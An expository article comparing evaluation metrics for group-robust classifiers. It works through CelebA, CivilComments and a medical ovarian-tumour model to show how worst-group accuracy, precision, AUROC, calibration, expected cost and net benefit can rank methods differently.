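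Adding precision, AUROC and calibration error to a Waterbirds result can't show whether a method would cope with a cue that is harder to recognize or with a group missing from training, because these metrics describe the same networks, trained on the same misleading background and tested on the same birds. An unlucky sample of waterbirds on land would also lower worst-group accuracy, adjusted accuracy and probably AUROC together, so agreement among them for that reason is not independent confirmation.

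## What should a full panel of metrics contain?

A full panel should show how accurate the classifier is in every group, how often its positive predictions are right in every attribute group, how well it ranks examples, and whether its probabilities match observed frequencies. Many papers report only worst-group and average accuracy. With two classes, researchers can calculate precision, F1, and balanced and adjusted accuracy from each group's accuracy and size, without new experiments. They disagree about which metric should come first. The best choice depends largely on whether they know how harmful different errors are and what mix of groups the classifier will be used on.

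### What papers report now

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares its training method, SCER, with earlier ones on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a dataset of coloured digits. Its main results table reports only average accuracy and WGA for each dataset. Most of the figures for ERM, GroupDRO and two other baselines come from SubpopBench, which lists eight more metrics for the same models.

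Precision, one of the missing metrics, can be estimated for SCER on CelebA. SCER has an average accuracy of 92.7%, or about 1,460 errors on 19,962 test images. Its WGA is 91.4%, so it misses at most 8.6% of the 2,660 blond people, or 229. The remaining errors, at least 1,230, must be other people labeled blond, which puts its precision for "blond" at about 65%, compared with 76.4% for ERM. (This assumes that every test image counts equally in the average, as in SubpopBench.) The table shows the improvement of almost 29 points in WGA but not the loss of about 11 points in precision.

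*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports worst-group and average accuracy for four of its five datasets, and AUROC only for ISIC, the skin lesion dataset. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* calls worst-group accuracy the typical measure of group robustness.

The habit extends beyond this field. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find which metrics 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences reported for two-class problems. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the relevant papers at ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), while AUROC was the most common metric at CHIL (health). Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss, and fewer than 5% at ICML.

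*Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review by Matos and colleagues, reports that medical fairness research also relies mostly on metrics tied to a decision threshold. Few metrics assess whether using a model leads to better decisions for each group of patients.

### The panel

The last column marks a minimum set for any paper that claims group robustness.

| Entry | Question it answers | Computed on | Main weakness | Minimum? |
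|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and number of test examples | Where does the classifier fail? | Every group | Noisy in small groups | Yes |
| WGA with an interval | How low could accuracy fall if the mix of groups changed? | The worst group | Ignores precision and calibration | Yes |
| Balanced and adjusted accuracy, with definitions | How accurate is it if classes, or groups, count equally? | Classes; groups | A mean can hide one bad group | No |
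| Precision for each class | How often is each kind of prediction right? | Whole test set | Can hide a much lower precision in one attribute group | Yes |
| Precision for the positive class at a stated base rate | How often is a positive prediction right for this kind of example? | Each attribute group | Noisy when positive predictions are few | Yes |
| Overall AUROC | Does it rank positives above negatives? | Whole test set | Ignores the threshold and the base rate | Yes |
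| AUROC within and across attribute groups | Would one threshold suit every group? | Each attribute group; pairs of them | Needs enough positives in each | No |
| Brier score or log loss | How close are the probabilities to the outcomes? | Whole test set; each attribute group | Hard to compare across base rates | Yes |
| Calibration error and plot, before and after recalibration | Are the probabilities right, and can a simple correction fix them? | Each attribute group | Small samples inflate the error | No |

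The first row is the most useful because, with two classes, a reader can use every group's accuracy and size to rebuild the confusion matrix for each attribute group. From these matrices, they can compute WGA, all three kinds of average accuracy, and both kinds of precision and F1, and can recompute the precisions for a different base rate. With more than two classes, the paper would need to print the confusion matrices. Balanced and adjusted accuracy are outside the minimum set because readers can compute them from this row.

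A paper should also state the decision threshold and the model selection rule, since either can change the results in the panel. It should include an ERM baseline with a threshold tuned on the same validation data the robust method used, to show how much of any gain in WGA comes from moving the threshold alone.

Some entries aren't worth computing for very small groups. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early rule of thumb that a test set should contain at least 100 to 200 examples of the rarer outcome. CelebA's 180 blond men fall within that range. For a group with 15 positives, a paper could report the raw counts and leave out the calibration plot.

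The other additions depend on how people will use the classifier:

| Use | What to add |
|---|---|
| Someone reads the stated probability | Calibration by attribute group, before and after recalibration |
| Staff can act on only a fixed number of cases | Precision and recall among the top-ranked cases, and each attribute group's share of them |
| All groups share one threshold | AUROC across attribute groups |
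| The costs of errors are known | Expected cost, overall and for each attribute group |
| The costs are known only roughly | Expected cost over the plausible range |
| The system returns sets of labels | Coverage and mean set size for each group |
| The system can abstain | Accuracy on answered cases and share answered, for each group |

The second row follows Flores and colleagues' distinction between independent decisions and decisions that compete for a fixed budget. If a hospital has ten intensive-care beds, one patient's score affects whether another gets a bed, so the ranking matters more than the probabilities. But if every patient above a certain risk can have a cheap blood test, it matters more that each probability is on the correct side of the threshold than how patients are ranked.

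### CivilComments with the available columns

Yang and colleagues report enough to fill in part of the panel for CivilComments, the toxic comment dataset. The last two rows are derived from the others. Recall follows from the precision and F1 for toxic comments:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

The false positive rate is then 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy.

| CivilComments | ERM | GroupDRO | LISA | DFR |
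|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 63.7% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 69.6% |
| Average accuracy | 85.4% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.2% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 77.7% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 78.1% |
| Precision, toxic | 57.8% | 49.6% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Precision, harmless | 93.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| F1, toxic | 63.1% | 60.3% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 90.0% | 88.8% | 89.1% | 89.5% |
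| ECE | 8.1% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| Recall, toxic (derived) | 69% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| False positive rate (derived) | 11% | 17% | 16% | 15% |

Judging by WGA alone, LISA is the best method, ten points ahead of ERM, and ERM is clearly the worst.

The other columns support only part of that conclusion. LISA beats GroupDRO on all ten of the benchmark's metrics, although several of the differences are small. But ERM has the best average accuracy, precision for toxic comments, F1, AUROC and ECE of the four methods. Balanced accuracy differs by only one point across the methods, so the robust methods mostly trade one kind of error for another. If we assume that 18% of comments are toxic, which reproduces all four average accuracies to within 0.2 points, then in every thousand comments LISA catches about 12 more toxic ones than ERM and wrongly flags about 38 more harmless ones.

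DFR has the highest ECE, but its AUROC is close to ERM's, so its scores may only need recalibration. Readers couldn't tell this from ECE alone.

The benchmark leaves out some of the most important entries, including the accuracy of each group. Without it, a website can't tell whether the worst group consists of toxic comments that the classifier misses or harmless ones that it flags, and these two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. ERM's worst group is probably toxic comments, since its overall recall is low, but LISA's could be either.

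Yang and colleagues also omit precision and calibration for each identity, the AUROCs across identities that Borkan and colleagues designed for this dataset, the Brier score, log loss, and any results after recalibration. The spread Yang and colleagues give for WGA covers only differences between training runs. They also don't include an ERM baseline with a tuned threshold, which could matter a lot here because scaling ERM's scores closed most of the gap in WGA in Seo and Han's experiments on CivilComments.

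### From error rates to one expected cost

Someone who knows the base rate and the cost of each kind of error can combine recall and the false positive rate into one number:

expected cost = cost of a miss × b × (1 − recall) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − b) × false positive rate

Suppose wrongly flagging a harmless comment carries a penalty of 1. The table gives the total penalty per thousand comments at different penalties for missing a toxic one.

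| Toxic share | Cost of a miss | ERM | GroupDRO | LISA | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1 | 146 | 182 | 173 | 168 |
| 18% | 3 | 256 | 265 | 259 | 256 |
| 18% | 5 | 366 | 348 | 346 | 344 |
| 5% | 5 | 182 | 220 | 210 | 205 |

For ERM in the third row, the weighted error total is 5 × 180 × 0.305 + 820 × 0.111, or about 366. ERM has the lowest total when misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the robust methods have lower totals when a miss is at least three to four times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of comments are toxic, ERM has the lowest total even when a miss is five times as bad. The three robust methods differ too little to rank, given the rounding in the published figures.

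The comparison is unfair to ERM, however, because it keeps every classifier at a threshold of 0.5. For calibrated probabilities, the cheapest threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 1/6, or about 17%, when a miss is five times as bad. Since ERM has the highest AUROC of the four, an ERM network with that threshold could well be the cheapest option in every row. Flores and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion: ordinary training followed by recalibration gave the highest overall net benefit.

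Net benefit is a version of expected cost that is common in medicine. At a threshold t, it is

net benefit = true positives/N − false positives/N × t/(1 − t)

The threshold t determines the weight t/(1 − t). A doctor who operates whenever the risk is above 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of the value of a true positive. If expected cost uses the same weighting, it always ranks classifiers at a given threshold in the same order as net benefit.

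Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using test data on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones, for a net benefit of 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.443. Performing advanced surgery on everyone would have a net benefit of 434/894 − 460/894 × 1/9, or 0.428. Compared with treating everyone, using the model is therefore worth about 14 more correctly treated cancers per thousand women, a comparison that accuracy figures don't provide.

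A full panel should include expected cost for each attribute group as well as overall, because an average can hide a badly served group. The earlier CelebA estimates imply that, for every thousand men, switching from ERM to GroupDRO would correctly label about seven more blond men but mislabel about 49 more non-blond men as blond. Accuracy on blond men would rise by about 30 points, but for men as a whole the switch is worthwhile only if a miss is at least roughly seven times as bad as a false alarm.

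Even if nobody knows the future mix of groups, the expected cost can be bounded, because, as with accuracy, no mix can do worse than the worst group. The expected cost per example is (1 − recall) × the cost of a miss in a group of positives, and the false positive rate × the cost of a false alarm in a group of negatives. When both errors cost 1, the highest group cost is 1 − WGA, so reporting WGA amounts to reporting the worst-case expected cost with both errors treated as equally bad. If the costs differ, the bound is the largest group error rate after each rate is multiplied by the cost of that group's error.

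### The case against F1 and fixed thresholds

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 metrics for medical prediction models against two criteria. A metric should be "proper", meaning that no model can be expected to score better than one that outputs the correct probabilities. It should also either measure statistical performance alone or account correctly for the consequences of errors. Seventeen metrics met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

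They object to F1 because it ignores true negatives, has no simple interpretation, depends on which class is called positive, and imposes a trade-off between precision and recall that nobody chose. They limit this criticism to decisions where true negatives matter, and make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where there is no clear way to count the places without a lesion.

Their criticism of threshold-based metrics goes further. They consider accuracy, balanced accuracy, recall and precision all improper at most thresholds that a doctor would use. ADNEX shows what this means in practice. The model understated the risk of cancer in the test data, so they recalibrated it with a logistic regression:

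| ADNEX, threshold of 10% | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cancers / predicted cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Recall | 95% | 98% |
| True negative rate | 64% | 42% |
| Precision | 72% | 61% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The probabilities improved, but accuracy fell by ten points and F1 by six. With higher probabilities, more women were above the 10% threshold, which added 13 correctly flagged cancers and 105 false alarms. At nine false alarms to one cancer, that is very slightly worthwhile, so net benefit rose by 0.001. Accuracy counts the same change as 105 new mistakes against 13 corrections. (The Brier score may be a little flattering, because the correction appears to have been fitted and tested on the same patients.)

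WGA, which Van Calster and colleagues don't discuss, has the same weakness. If these women formed a single attribute group, WGA would be the lower of recall and the true negative rate, and recalibration would have reduced it from 64% to 42%.

Flores and colleagues raise a different objection to fixed thresholds, that people often disagree on which one to use. Doctors may offer tamoxifen to women with a high risk of breast cancer, but different sources set the cut-off at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't inform such decisions, because it measures expected cost only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

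They recommend averaging expected cost over the plausible range of thresholds. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1, the Brier score equals twice the expected cost averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. (Their version of this formula omits the factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings.) Critics have objected that the full range includes thresholds no doctor would use. To restrict it to a range from a to b, Flores and colleagues move every probability below a up to a and every probability above b down to b, then compute

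bounded Brier score = mean of (y − limited probability)² − mean of (y − limited label)²

where the limited label is a for negatives and b for positives.

The range of thresholds a score covers can reverse a ranking of models. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had trained for a threshold of 2%. This model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3%, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the most useful model for this decision.

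### One headline number or several

Both research teams argue against relying on accuracy but disagree about what should replace it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. The published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same four.

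They keep discrimination and calibration separate because poor discrimination suggests that the model needs better inputs, while poor calibration may need only a correction or may indicate that the patients differ from those in the training data. A single score combines the two problems, though they acknowledge that Brier scores and log loss are more convenient for comparing models.

Flores and colleagues prefer a single score because AUROC and ECE have no common scale. If one model has an AUROC two points higher and another has an ECE three points lower, those numbers don't determine which is better. The Brier score and log loss put both kinds of error on the same scale, and can still be split into calibration and discrimination parts. In the breast cancer data, a standard XGBoost model had a lower AUROC than a logistic regression (0.574 vs. 0.601) but a slightly better log loss (0.155 vs.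 0.156), because its better calibration made up for its worse ranking. The difference in log loss is tiny, so this is better evidence that a single score can settle such a comparison than that XGBoost is the better model.

They also disagree about AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues include it in their core set and see no grounds for calling it misleading when positives are rare. Flores and colleagues consider it suitable for allocating a limited resource, but not for independent decisions. When AUROC is read as an average loss, the model's own scores determine the weight on each threshold, and so effectively determine how heavily each type of error counts. This is a good reason not to choose a classifier by AUROC alone, but it matters less in the panel, where AUROC mainly helps show whether a robust method improved the ranking or only moved the threshold.

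A single score has a further problem for group-robust classifiers, which researchers train because the mix of groups may change. An expected cost computed on one mix could favour a classifier that relies on the background, just as average accuracy can. Flores and colleagues assume that the base rate stays the same between training and use, and leave changes in the population to future work.

A hospital that knows its patient population and the costs of classification errors should therefore use expected cost as its main metric, and check it for each attribute group. A research paper usually has no particular population or agreed error costs in view, so WGA remains a reasonable headline metric. If the paper also reports the accuracy and size of every group, the hospital can calculate the expected cost at the published threshold.
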